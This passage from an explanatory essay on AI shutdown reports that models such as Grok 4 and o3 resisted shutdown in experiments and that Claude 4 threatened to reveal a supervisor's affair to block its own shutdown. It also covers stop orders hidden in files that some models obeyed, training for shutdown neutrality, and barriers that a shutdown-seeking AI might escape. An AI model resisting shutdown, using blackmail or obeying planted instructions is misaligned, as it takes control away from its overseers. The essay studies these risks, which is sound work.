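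Those models had instructions to solve the problems but none to allow a shutdown. When the user's message also told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its resistance to 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent only when the message gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

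The position of the instruction also mattered. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law paper on interrupting AI agents, reports that most models in the experiment resisted more when the instruction was in the *system prompt* than when it was in the user's message. A developer would naturally put the instruction in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users don't see and that rank above anything they type.

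Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance. As Thorstad reports, when they told three leading models to let the shutdown happen by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they said that a more capable system would replace the models after the shutdown, although a model that valued its own survival should have resisted more in that case. The models also complied when the shutdown request came only after they had finished the math.

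These results are evidence against the models having a final goal of staying on, at least a strong one. They fit much better with the models having an instrumental reason to stay on, since a model that stops halfway can't finish the problems. Clear instructions may have outweighed that reason without removing it. If so, developers can write better instructions for the cases they foresee, but the reason could still lead a model to resist shutdown in a case they didn't.

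Thorstad also advises caution because the experiment used a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, and because only Grok 4 still resisted often after being plainly told to comply. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading seems too generous to o3 and GPT-5, which stopped resisting only after someone told them to. The most capable models also resisted most, which is concerning, although thirteen models are too few to establish a trend.

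Tests that put more pressure on a model can produce more alarming behavior. In one that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. *The Law of Stop* contrasts such engineered dilemmas with a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios. In that benchmark, resisting shutdown was among the rarest motives for misbehavior, at roughly 16 percent.

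### Interrupting agents at work

*ShutdownMod*, a test method from Biyani and colleagues, can turn almost any task into a shutdown test. They take the record of an AI agent's work, cut it off at some point, insert a shutdown request and see how a model responds. The request may be a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, or a notice of a production failure, a scheduled shutdown, a canceled task or a nearly exhausted budget. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the authorized operator.

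Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models. They used 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions from SWE-chat, in which developers had worked with an AI agent. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. A smaller set of runs left out the signature and the option to check it. Non-compliance was as follows, in percent:

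| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
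| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 |

Without the check, the model simply kept working in 77 percent of the non-compliant responses, without refusing or asking for a delay. This may be sensible when anyone could have written the request. With the check, the figures slightly overstate how often some models complied, because they exclude replies that neither stopped nor continued the work. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen actually stopped in only 74 percent of the tests.

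Biyani and colleagues also used another AI model to sort the reasons that models gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, 39 percent of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious, though few of those models had used the signature check. Another 22 percent gave priority to the task. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason. When models failed to obey a plain order to stop on SWE-chat, 46 percent of the responses accepted the order but then used the command for postponing, which looks more like a mistake with the controls than resistance.

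If models resist shutdown because their work is unfinished, resistance might rise as they near the end of a task. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3 percent near the start of the record to 1.2 percent near the end, where models also wrote more often that they had nearly finished. But on Terminal-Bench, resistance was lowest at the end, mainly because Qwen expressed less suspicion of the requests.

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate how likely each record was to come from a test. SWE-chat records averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for records of real use, while both benchmarks averaged about 0.95 or more. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary programming work. Four of the seven models had no recorded non-compliance in those results.

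Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in the method. The test starts only when the shutdown request arrives, so an agent that had manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. The method also tests only whether models resist shutdown to complete their current task, not whether they resist to pursue a goal they picked up in training.

### Training for neutrality

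Developers might be able to train away an AI system's preference for staying on instead of outweighing it with instructions. Thornley's first theorem predicts that an agent will interfere with its shutdown button if it prefers the button pressed or prefers it unpressed. He therefore proposes training agents to prefer one run over another only when both are the same length. Given a choice between a short run and a long one, such an agent picks at random and then does as well as it can in the time it has.

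Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tested a reward scheme for this on simple agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to more advanced learning methods and to language models. In one of their small grid worlds, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down. It can also press a button that delays shutdown by one step, which gives it time to reach a coin worth 4. The agent goes through the same grid many times, and for each coin it receives

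reward = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × (*c*/*m*)

*c* is the value of the coin and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. The best coin therefore scores 1 in both short and long runs, so the long run has no built-in advantage. The other factor lowers the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. In that factor, *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of lengths on offer, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, which Cullen and colleagues set at 0.9 for the grid worlds.

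Suppose the agent has made two long runs and is starting its third. If it chooses a long run, the exponent is 2 − 1 = 1 and the best coin earns a reward of 0.9. If it chooses a short run, the exponent is 0 − 1 = −1 and the best coin earns about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately alternate. Thornley and colleagues proved that its best policy is to choose between the two lengths at random with equal probability, and to collect as much as possible either way.

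Cullen and colleagues score agents on two measures. *Neutrality* is how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths, calculated with the entropy formula from information theory. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. An agent that chooses each length half the time but always takes the coin worth 2 scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

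On 200 grids not used in training, agents trained by two standard methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. They were 11 and 18 percent more useful than agents trained on ordinary coin rewards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version of the same work, reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before the training, Qwen chose the long option with probability 0.995 and Llama with probability 0.789. Afterward, both probabilities were close to 0.5, and the models still almost always chose the best option of each length.

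A harder test is whether a neutral model will give up points to delay its shutdown. Suppose a short run is worth 4 points and a long run 10, and the two are equally likely, so the expected value is 7. By giving up 1 point in either case, the model can raise the chance of a long run to 90 percent. The expected value is then 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4, so a model that maximizes expected value makes this trade. A neutral model should not make it, because it would get 1 point less whether the run is short or long.

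The training covered only choices with certain outcomes, but it also changed the models' choices in gambles of this kind. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Qwen's average probability of accepting a loss to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 before the training to 0.30 after it, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Accepting the loss was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the test questions before the training and on at most about 1 percent afterward. But Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. A 23 or 30 percent chance of interfering with shutdown would still be far too high in a powerful system.

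Thorstad objects that neutral agents pass up large gains from longer runs, and compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as a neutral agent ignores that its choice affects how long it will run.

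The comparison is accurate, but the agent is supposed to reason this way. Cullen and colleagues accept that their usefulness score differs from the total coins collected. They chose it because an agent that always took the longer run to get more coins would have the preference that might lead it to resist shutdown. How much this limits the agent's usefulness depends on what counts as influencing shutdown. If an empty battery counts, a neutral coffee robot might not spend a minute recharging to gain another day of work. If only the off switch counts, the robot loses little that its owner would want.

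### Models that stop themselves

A trained Qwen model chose the shorter run about half the time because its reward made it indifferent to the length of a run. It would have chosen short runs less often if they had begun to earn less reward than long ones. Behavior that ends a run can have several causes, so an observer could mistake this indifference for a goal of being off.

When AI systems shut themselves down, the most common cause is probably that someone asked them to. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, models issued the stop command themselves on request in 97 percent of cases on SWE-bench and SWE-chat and 90 percent on Terminal-Bench. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* distinguishes agents that head for shutdown as soon as they can from a broader class of agents that shut down eventually. An agent in the broader class may have ways to avoid shutdown but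 not use them.

Some models also stopped when nobody with authority had asked. Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's emergency order in files, code and database results that each model read during its work. They did this 32 times per model, with no signature check available, and stopping was now the wrong response. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times, Grok 4.6 15 times, GPT-5.6-Sol 12 times, Fable 5 once and Qwen 3.8 27B never. Fable and Qwen were also among the models most likely to ignore a genuine but unsigned request on Terminal-Bench. A tendency to follow any instruction to stop explains Gemini's behavior without assuming that it valued being off.

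Developers can also give an AI system a way to stop. For example, a company might train a chatbot to use a command that ends abusive conversations. The command ends one conversation, but the model and its other copies keep running. The chatbot is doing what its training rewarded, and its behavior isn't evidence that it wants to be shut down.

It is also easy to mistake the surrounding software's actions for the model's. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's resistance takes effect only when a program carries out the model's output, and the same is true of a model's command to stop. In the *ShutdownMod* tests, the command was only a recorded answer and didn't permanently shut anything down.

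To test whether a model has shutdown as a goal, researchers would have to give it a working stop command while its task is unfinished, without asking it to use the command. A model that stopped immediately might have that goal, or it might be escaping a penalty for running, like the robot that loses 0.8 points at every step. If the model still stopped when continuing would earn a modest net reward, and did so across many different tasks, shutdown as a final goal would become a serious explanation.

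## When a system that people depend on stops itself

A shutdown-seeking AI could do its most serious harm after years of good work. In a scenario that Conitzer describes, the barrier at first keeps a very powerful AI from shutting itself down, so it helps people with many things instead. They come to depend on it heavily, perhaps even for their survival, before it finds a way to shut itself down.

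An AI that shuts itself down does much more harm once people depend on it, even if nothing has malfunctioned and its goals have stayed the same. An early shutdown leaves some work unfinished and gives the operators a useful warning. Years later, a shutdown may halt a hospital's drug orders or a city's water pumps, and the warning comes too late to prevent the damage.

The danger is greatest when the whole service stops. If one copy out of thousands shuts itself down, the others can usually cover its work.

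### Barriers that yield to long effort

Conitzer thinks the scenario could happen if the AI's way out is inherently slow. A simple example is a lock with 1,000 combinations, where the AI can try one a day. The chance that it opens the lock is 1 in 1,000 on the first day and 1 in 100 after 900 failures. By then, people who have watched the lock hold for more than two years probably trust it more than they did at first, although the daily risk is ten times higher.

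The lock is also a poor tripwire, because any AI that keeps trying will eventually open it, whether or not the AI has gained a dangerous ability. An AI may give up on a set of puzzles after a few failures, because each failure suggests that it can't solve them, but each failed combination leaves fewer to try and so gives the AI more reason to continue. If the AI values shutdown as much as 100 days' work, and the lock has 150 combinations that each take a day to try, the search will take about 75 days on average, so the AI has reason to start.

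This is why Conitzer prefers puzzles that an AI solves at once or never. A made-up example shows how much the timing can matter. Let the loss from a shutdown grow by one unit for each month of use, and let the AI have a 2 percent chance of stopping in each month that it is still running. The chance that it stops within three years is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52 percent. The expected loss is

0.02 × 1 + (0.98 × 0.02) × 2 + (0.98² × 0.02) × 3 + ... ≈ 8.4 units

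with the sum running to the thirty-sixth month. If the same 52 percent chance falls entirely in the first month, the expected loss is only about 0.5 units.

| | Slow barrier | Quick barrier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a stop within three years | 52% | 52% |
| Expected loss from the stop | 8.4 units | 0.5 units |
| Expected months of use | 25.8 | 17.9 |

The last row favors the slow barrier, which gives people about eight more months of use on average. If each month is worth more than one unit to them, they do better with the slow barrier despite the larger loss. Conitzer's preference therefore depends on how quickly the loss grows. If it grew with the square of the number of months, so that a stop in the twelfth month caused a loss of 144 units, the slow barrier's expected loss would be about 192 units. A month of use would then have to be worth more than 24 units to make up for the larger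 loss. When people depend on the AI for their survival, no number of months of use would make up for losing it. The table also understates the case for the quick barrier, because people who lose an AI in the first month can spend the next three years using something else.

Martin and colleagues proved that their model agent becomes surer of its own survival the longer it survives. People who rely on a barrier may reason in a similar way. Suppose they start out thinking that the AI either can never get out or has a 2 percent chance of getting out each month, and that these two possibilities are equally likely. After three years without a stop, they should lower the probability of the second possibility from 50 percent to about 33. The chance of a stop in the next month has fallen from 1 percent to about 0.65 percent, but the loss it would cause has risen from 1 unit to 37. So although they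 are right to be more confident, their expected loss for the next month has risen from 0.01 units to about 0.24.

Designers can find it hard to tell in advance which kind of barrier they have built. One of Conitzer's suggested exits is a website that frees the AI as soon as anyone visits the site. If the AI had a one-in-a-million chance of persuading a user to visit in any one conversation, then at a thousand conversations a day, the chance of at least one visit would take about 1,000 days to reach 63 percent. At a million conversations a day, it would reach 63 percent on the first day. The same exit therefore works faster in a larger service, and a service that starts small may run for years before anyone finds out which kind of barrier it has.

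### Going back to an earlier AI

If the AI stops, people might return to a previous, slightly less capable AI that never found a way to shut itself down. Conitzer accepts that this could work if the damage from the shutdown isn't too immediate. A firm that uses an AI to prepare its annual accounts can wait a week while someone restarts last year's model, but an electricity grid has to match supply to demand every second. The earlier AI also has to be good enough at the work, which is less likely if people have given the newer one jobs that no earlier AI could do.

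Returning to the earlier AI would also make it more realistic to assume, as Conitzer's safety theorem does, that people stop creating stronger AIs as soon as one shuts itself down. A society can stop at that point if it can manage with a weaker AI. If it can't, it has to choose between doing without the newer AI and restarting it behind a stronger barrier, and dependence makes restarting it very tempting.

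But Conitzer points out that the newer AI may have got out because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicized discovery, rather than greater capability, and that earlier AIs may then be able to shut themselves down too. For example, the barrier might open to any AI that enters the solution to a hard mathematical problem. An earlier AI that can't solve the problem will stay inside if the newer AI solves it unaided, but if mathematicians publish the solution, any AI that can read and copy it can get out. The earlier AI's years of reliable service show only that it couldn't find the solution by itself.

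An earlier AI may not know about the discovery, because its training ended first. It could still find out from the news, if it has access, or from a user who pastes an article into a message. The shutdown itself could generate that news coverage. Conitzer wants people to study each shutdown before going further, but if they publish a detailed account of how the newer AI shut itself down, they may be giving earlier AIs instructions.

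Operators could replace the puzzle before they restart an earlier AI. If the newer AI got out by reading a published solution, a new puzzle of the same difficulty only restores the old barrier. If it got out through its own ability, restarting the newer AI behind a harder puzzle ignores the warning. The operators need time to find out which happened, but people waiting for their medicine will press them to hurry.

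### When every copy stops

A published discovery could also free every copy of the same model to shut itself down at about the same time, because the copies have the same abilities and, usually, the same goal. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several systems fail at once from a shared cause.

A service might run on 1,000 copies of an AI system, each with a 2 percent chance of stopping in a given month. If the chances are independent, about 20 copies stop in a typical month and the other 980 can take over their work. If a single event would stop every copy, the average is still 20 a month, but nothing stops in 98 percent of months, and in the other 2 percent the whole service stops with no copies left to take over. An operator who had seen only quiet months might think the second arrangement was safer.

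Slow barriers can also make many copies shut down at once. If 1,000 copies start on the same day with the same combination lock and try the combinations in the same order, they all open it on the same day, even without communicating. Giving each copy a different combination would spread out the shutdowns, but it wouldn't help if someone published a way to open every lock. Conitzer's rule that help from other AIs doesn't count toward the goal wouldn't help either, because each copy could still read about the discovery.

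Restarting the copies with a new combination could gain the operators many months if the fresh copies have no memory of the earlier search, because they have to begin again at the first combination. But a fresh copy that can look up the solution will shut itself down again almost immediately.

### How the motive affects the stop

An AI that would shut down only for people's sake has to count the harm that its absence would do. Suppose people have used such an AI for two years, so an abrupt stop would do them 24 units of harm, and the AI discovers a fault in itself that does them 3 units of harm a month. If it spent four months preparing people and other systems to take over, stopping would then do only 2 units of harm. The total harm would be 4 × 3 + 2 = 14 units, which is less than 24, so the AI should hand over its work before it stops.

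If the fault did 10 units of harm a month, the handover would do 42 units of harm and the AI should stop at once. In either case, delaying without a handover would make things worse because people would keep growing more dependent on the AI. The AI also needs to know who relies on it. For example, a considerate coffee robot might switch itself off without warning because it wrongly believed the office still had a kettle.

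An AI whose only final goal is shutdown gives no weight to people's losses. If being off is worth 1 to it and its daily discount factor is 0.99, waiting thirty days to hand over its work lowers the value of shutdown to 0.74 and gives it nothing in return. Goldstein and Robinson write that such an AI, if it can reach its off button, "will simply push it and be done." They count this as an advantage, since the AI won't gather resources or resist anyone first. But it also means that the AI stops without notice to the people who depend on it.

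There is an exception if the AI wants to *stay* off. People who badly need it will try to turn it back on, so it may have a selfish reason to leave them with a substitute. Suppose each day off is worth 1, so being off forever is worth 100 with the same discount factor. If the AI stops abruptly, and its users restart it after twenty days and permanently prevent it from shutting down again, it gets only about 18. If it first spends thirty days on a handover and then stays off because nobody needs it, it gets 74. But the AI would prefer sabotage to a handover if sabotage were quicker and equally reliable at preventing a restart.

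Real systems may not fit either description. Thorstad points out that an AI may have several final goals, and that what helps with one need not help with the whole set. To predict what the AI will do, we also need to know how it balances conflicting goals. He makes the point about self-preservation, but it applies equally to shutdown. Conitzer's AI is designed to have shutdown as its primary goal and helpfulness as its secondary one.

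If shutdown has strict priority, the AI will hand over its work only when this doesn't delay its shutdown or make it less certain, which will be rare. An AI that weighs shutdown against the loss to people has more reason to hand over first as dependence grows. Suppose being off is worth 100 to it if it stops at once and 74 if it stops after a thirty-day handover, and it subtracts one point for each unit of loss to people. Suppose also that a handover would prevent the whole loss. As before, the loss from an immediate stop grows by one unit a month. The AI then does better to stop at once during the first 26 months and to hand over first after that.

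Suppose that nobody can take over the work and that the AI assigns a value of 0 to staying on. After 100 months, or a little over eight years, the loss to people from a shutdown outweighs the value of being off, so the AI stays on even if it can reach the button. This protects the people who depend on it, but it also means that shutdown no longer works as a safeguard. The AI could gain a dangerous ability in its ninth year and not shut down, because too many people need it.

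A handover also delays shutdown, a delay Conitzer wants to avoid, and gives the AI a reason to act in the world just when its designers trust it least. The designers can't fully have both a fast shutdown and one that protects the people who depend on the system. Rewarding the AI for each step of a handover could repeat the mistake that Marklund and colleagues studied, in which an agent collects reward for approaching shutdown but never shuts down.

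An AI that shuts itself down as a means to another goal may also do so without considering the people who depend on it. A robot that switches itself off to escape a penalty for running has no more reason to warn the office than one that wants to be off for its own sake. Whether the AI gives any weight to people's welfare matters more to them than whether it wants shutdown as a means or as an end.

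### Earlier accounts of the same danger

Long before anyone proposed that an AI might aim at its own shutdown, writers had described societies that collapse when a machine stops. Forster (1909), in *The Machine Stops*, imagined people living underground in isolated rooms while a Machine meets their every need. The Machine breaks down rather than choosing to stop. According to Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021), the people put up with smelly bathwater and spoiled music, and the committee in charge of repairs tells those who complain that it will forward their complaints in turn. These faults are warnings, but the people get used to them. An AI that works perfectly until it finds a way to shut itself down would give its users no such warnings.

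Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, take seriously the danger that an AI could gain control of the whole world and then halt. Everything it controlled would stop, possibly including critical infrastructure, brain implants and protection against other AIs. Some machines might keep running without supervision, such as military drones that could start wars. The more advanced the AI, the more dangerous its halt could be.

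Turchin and Denkenberger suggest several reasons an AI might halt, including hardware faults, software bugs, a failed switch to a new version of its own code, and the completion of the task it was built for. They also cite Turing's proof about the halting problem and conclude that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. That conclusion is too strong, because Turing showed only that no single method can decide the question for every program. People may still be able to answer it for many particular programs.

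They also suggest that an AI might conclude that no goal can be proved from observed facts, decide that its own goals are arbitrary, and halt. But if no goal has any support, the goal of halting has none either, so the argument gives the AI no more reason to stop than to carry on. Such an AI might still halt because of how its software handles the conclusion, but that would be a malfunction.

Turchin and Denkenberger think a late halt is improbable but neglected by researchers. Their estimate doesn't apply to Conitzer's AI, because none of the causes they list is a persistent goal of being off. An AI with that goal will take any opportunity it finds, whereas a bug may never occur.

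The closest match is Asimov's 1958 short story *All the Troubles of the World*, in which a computer called Multivac directs the Earth's economy and predicts crimes before people commit them. One day it reports a 12.3 percent probability of its own destruction, a crime worse than murder. Officials put the man it names under observation and later arrest him, but the probability rises to 22.4 percent. The arrest is part of Multivac's plan, because it leads the man's sixteen-year-old son to ask Multivac how to help his father. Multivac sends the boy to a lever that would burn out enough circuits to need a month of repairs.

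The officials catch the boy in time. One says that even a short stop would have brought down the government and the economy. Another expects Multivac to learn deceit with practice and eventually succeed in ending itself. The barrier would then only delay it, which is the kind of barrier Conitzer warns against. When this second official asks Multivac what it wants most, it answers that it wants to die.

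He thinks it is tired of carrying everyone's troubles. If so, it wants to escape a burden, and lightening that burden might change its mind. But the officials have been planning to have it predict disease as well. They can no longer trust its instructions, any of which might be part of another attempt, and they have no other way to run the economy.

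## How lost skills and missing substitutes enlarge the loss

The officials who run Multivac fear even a month of repairs because nothing else can do its work. Most services are easier to replace. The loss when a system stops depends on how much work it does, how much of that work a fallback can do, how long the stoppage lasts, and how long recovery takes. These factors matter whether an AI shuts itself down or a regulator bans it, so ordinary bans and outages provide evidence about the harm a self-shutdown would cause.

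### Lost gains and real harm

Suppose an office handled 60 cases a day before it adopted AI and handles 100 with it. If the staff can still do 60 unaided, each day without the AI costs 40 cases. The office has lost its gain and is back where it started. But if the staff can now do only 20, each day costs 80 cases and leaves the office 40 below where it began. Those last 40 are the harm from dependence, like the extra fifteen minutes per cup in the office that threw out its kettle. In general:

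loss = (daily output with AI − daily output of the fallback) × days stopped + shortfall during recovery

If 100 new cases arrive each day, a stop of ten working days leaves a backlog of 400 cases if the staff can do 60 a day without the AI, and 800 if they can do 20. Once the AI returns, the office might manage 110 a day by working late, which leaves 10 a day for the backlog. At that rate, the smaller backlog takes 40 working days to clear and the larger one takes 80, or almost four months.

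If the AI never returns, the staff have to relearn the work. Suppose their output rises steadily from 20 to 60 cases a day over 100 working days. Over that period, they complete 2,000 fewer cases than they would have at their old level. But the office completed 40 extra cases a day while it used the AI, so 50 days of use would have made up for this loss. An office that had used the AI for two years would still be well ahead.

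Becoming dependent on an AI system can therefore be reasonable when the extra work done earlier makes up for the work missed later. It is much less reasonable in a hospital, because a patient who needs treatment on the day the system stops isn't helped by doctors having treated more patients last year.

### Why spending is a poor guide to exposure

The office could lose much more output than an estimate based on its AI bill would predict, depending on how easily other inputs can replace the AI. If AI accounts for 5 percent of spending and the office loses 90 percent of its AI, multiplying the two gives an estimated loss of 4.5 percent of output.

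Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. A high value means that users can easily replace one input with another, and a value near zero means that they need the inputs in almost fixed proportions. A common formula for output, the constant-elasticity production function, is

output = [0.05 × *A*^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.95 × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

*A* is the amount of AI and *L* is everything else, mostly labor. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1 and the weight of 0.05 matches AI's share of spending. If *A* falls to 0.1 and σ is 0.5, both inner exponents are −1, so the bracket is 0.05 ÷ 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.45. Output is then 1 ÷ 1.45, or about 0.69, a loss of 31 percent. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *A*^0.05 × *L*^0.95, which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

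| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if 1% of the AI goes | Output lost if 90% goes | AI's share of spending after the 90% loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 0.05% | 7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 0.05% | 31% | 34% |

For a tiny loss, the elasticity makes almost no difference. This follows from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that if oil producers become 1 percent less efficient, total output falls by 1 percent times their sales as a share of the economy. Under perfect competition, this calculation requires no information about supply chains or substitutes.

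AI's share of spending can change as the disruption grows. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to allow for this. The correction is like removing the AI in many small steps and applying the theorem at each one. When σ is 1, AI's share stays at 5 percent throughout and the steps add up to a loss of 11 percent. When σ is 0.5, users bid up the price of the little AI that remains, its share climbs to 34 percent, and each step causes a larger loss than the last.

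This happened with oil in the 1970s. Baqaee reports that oil sales rose from 2 percent of the world economy in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980. The average was thus around 5 percent, two and a half times the starting share. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for this change, their estimate of the damage to world output rose by a similar factor, from 0.23 to 0.61 percent. They also compare Walmart with electricity production. Each had sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP, but a large loss of electricity would do far more damage than a similar loss at Walmart, because Walmart's shoppers can go to another store.

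AI could resemble either one. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies in which short-run elasticities between firms' inputs were well below 1 and sometimes close to zero, which would make the bottom row of the table optimistic for a sudden stop. They also note that firms within one industry are usually good substitutes for each other, so losing one AI company should do much less harm than losing AI altogether, as long as its rivals don't fail at the same time.

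More time to adjust doesn't always solve the problem. Baqaee describes Belgian manufacturers whose unit costs rose by about 0.3 percent for each 1 percent of their suppliers that disappeared, and the increase lasted at least three years.

The elasticity for AI also depends partly on how much its users can do without it. If two offices pay the same bill for AI, the one whose staff can still do 60 cases a day on their own has a better substitute than the one whose staff can do only 20.

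### What bans and outages show

Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns on March 31, 2023, and allowed it back on April 28. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the regulators gave no warning and weren't responding to economic conditions. The ban was therefore a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event takes something away from one group but not from a similar one.

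*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that among Italian users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, who belonged to an organization, releases of finished software fell by about half in the first two business days. Their total activity on the site showed no systematic change, and releases soon recovered. The programmers seem to have put off releasing finished software for a few days while they found another way to work.

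*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compares newer GitHub users with more experienced ones. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), that analysis found that the ChatGPT ban had no significant overall effect and that less experienced users produced more and better work during it. GitHub Copilot, another AI coding assistant, stayed available, so the programmers had a substitute. *Beyond Code* also objects that the period was too short to reveal longer-term effects.

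Bertomeu and colleagues instead compared the stock market valuations of Italian firms during the ban and concluded that it had hurt productivity, according to *A cautionary tale* (2023), an article from Washington University in St. Louis. Valuations are indirect evidence because they also reflect what investors feared a longer ban would cost.

More recent studies look at what happens during outages. Lin, a professor at Singapore Management University, and his colleagues found that stock trading volume was roughly 10 percent below average when ChatGPT was down. For comparison, he cites a fall of 3 to 7 percent on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5 percent of US electricity customers. The comparison exaggerates ChatGPT's importance, because a ChatGPT outage can reach most of its users, while the power cut reached only a small share of electricity customers. *GenAI-Induced Retail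 Herding* (He, 2026), a study of small investors, reports 5.6 percent less trading volume and 6.3 percent fewer trades during outages. Investors clearly use ChatGPT, but a postponed trade may not harm anyone.

*AIDA* (2026) matches a registry of outages at several AI companies with activity on the Ethereum blockchain, where developers release programs that trade automatically. On the day of an outage lasting several hours, far fewer developers released new trading programs, but releases rebounded within days. Programs that the same developers had already released kept trading during the outage.

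So the loss depends partly on whether people use AI to build a tool or to do the daily work itself. A hospital whose AI wrote its scheduling software could still make schedules after the AI stopped, but one whose AI drew up the schedule every morning would have no schedule the next day.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that natural experiments are realistic but often lack data on how workers perform particular tasks. These studies also measure the drop from the level that people reached *with* AI, so a 10 percent drop could mean that people went back to their old level or that they fell below it. To tell lost gains from real harm, researchers need to know how well the same people, or similar ones, would work if they had never had the AI.

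### The practice that automation removes

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made a well-known argument for expecting people to fall below their old level of skill. She wrote about industrial plants where a machine controls the process and a human operator stands by to take over. The machine does the routine work that used to keep the operator in practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often.

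Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have less of it. This point doesn't fully apply to an AI that shuts itself down, because the work it leaves behind may be no harder than before, as with the office's cases.

Bainbridge also expected trouble because people need time to learn what a process is doing before they take it over. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Staff who take over from an AI without notice would first have to find out which cases it had finished and which it had left half done. The cases can at least wait while they check. Bainbridge notes that an aircraft's crew must keep it stable in flight and so can't simply stop and think.

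Experiments on people who lose an AI assistant give Bainbridge's argument some support. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes one in which 585 people solved fraction problems, 308 of them with an AI assistant at first. The 308 did better while they had the assistant. After the researchers took it away, they solved 71 percent of the last three problems, a smaller share than the control group, which had worked unaided throughout. They also skipped more problems, though that difference wasn't statistically significant overall.

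The control group shows how people do if they never adopt AI, so this result is evidence of real harm and not just a lost gain. The AI users may have missed practice rather than lost a skill they once had, but the effect is the same for an employer who needs a fallback.

Something similar can happen when people learn to program. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They also weren't significantly more efficient.

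In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help in the middle phase. In the last phase, without AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute and the others solved 3.86. Because people chose whether to ask, the weaker solvers may have asked more often. The AI users' scores with help overstated how well they would do alone by an average of 0.22 items per minute. Among people who never asked for help, earlier scores understated later ones by 0.15. A manager who looks only at daily output with AI would likewise overestimate how well staff could work without it.

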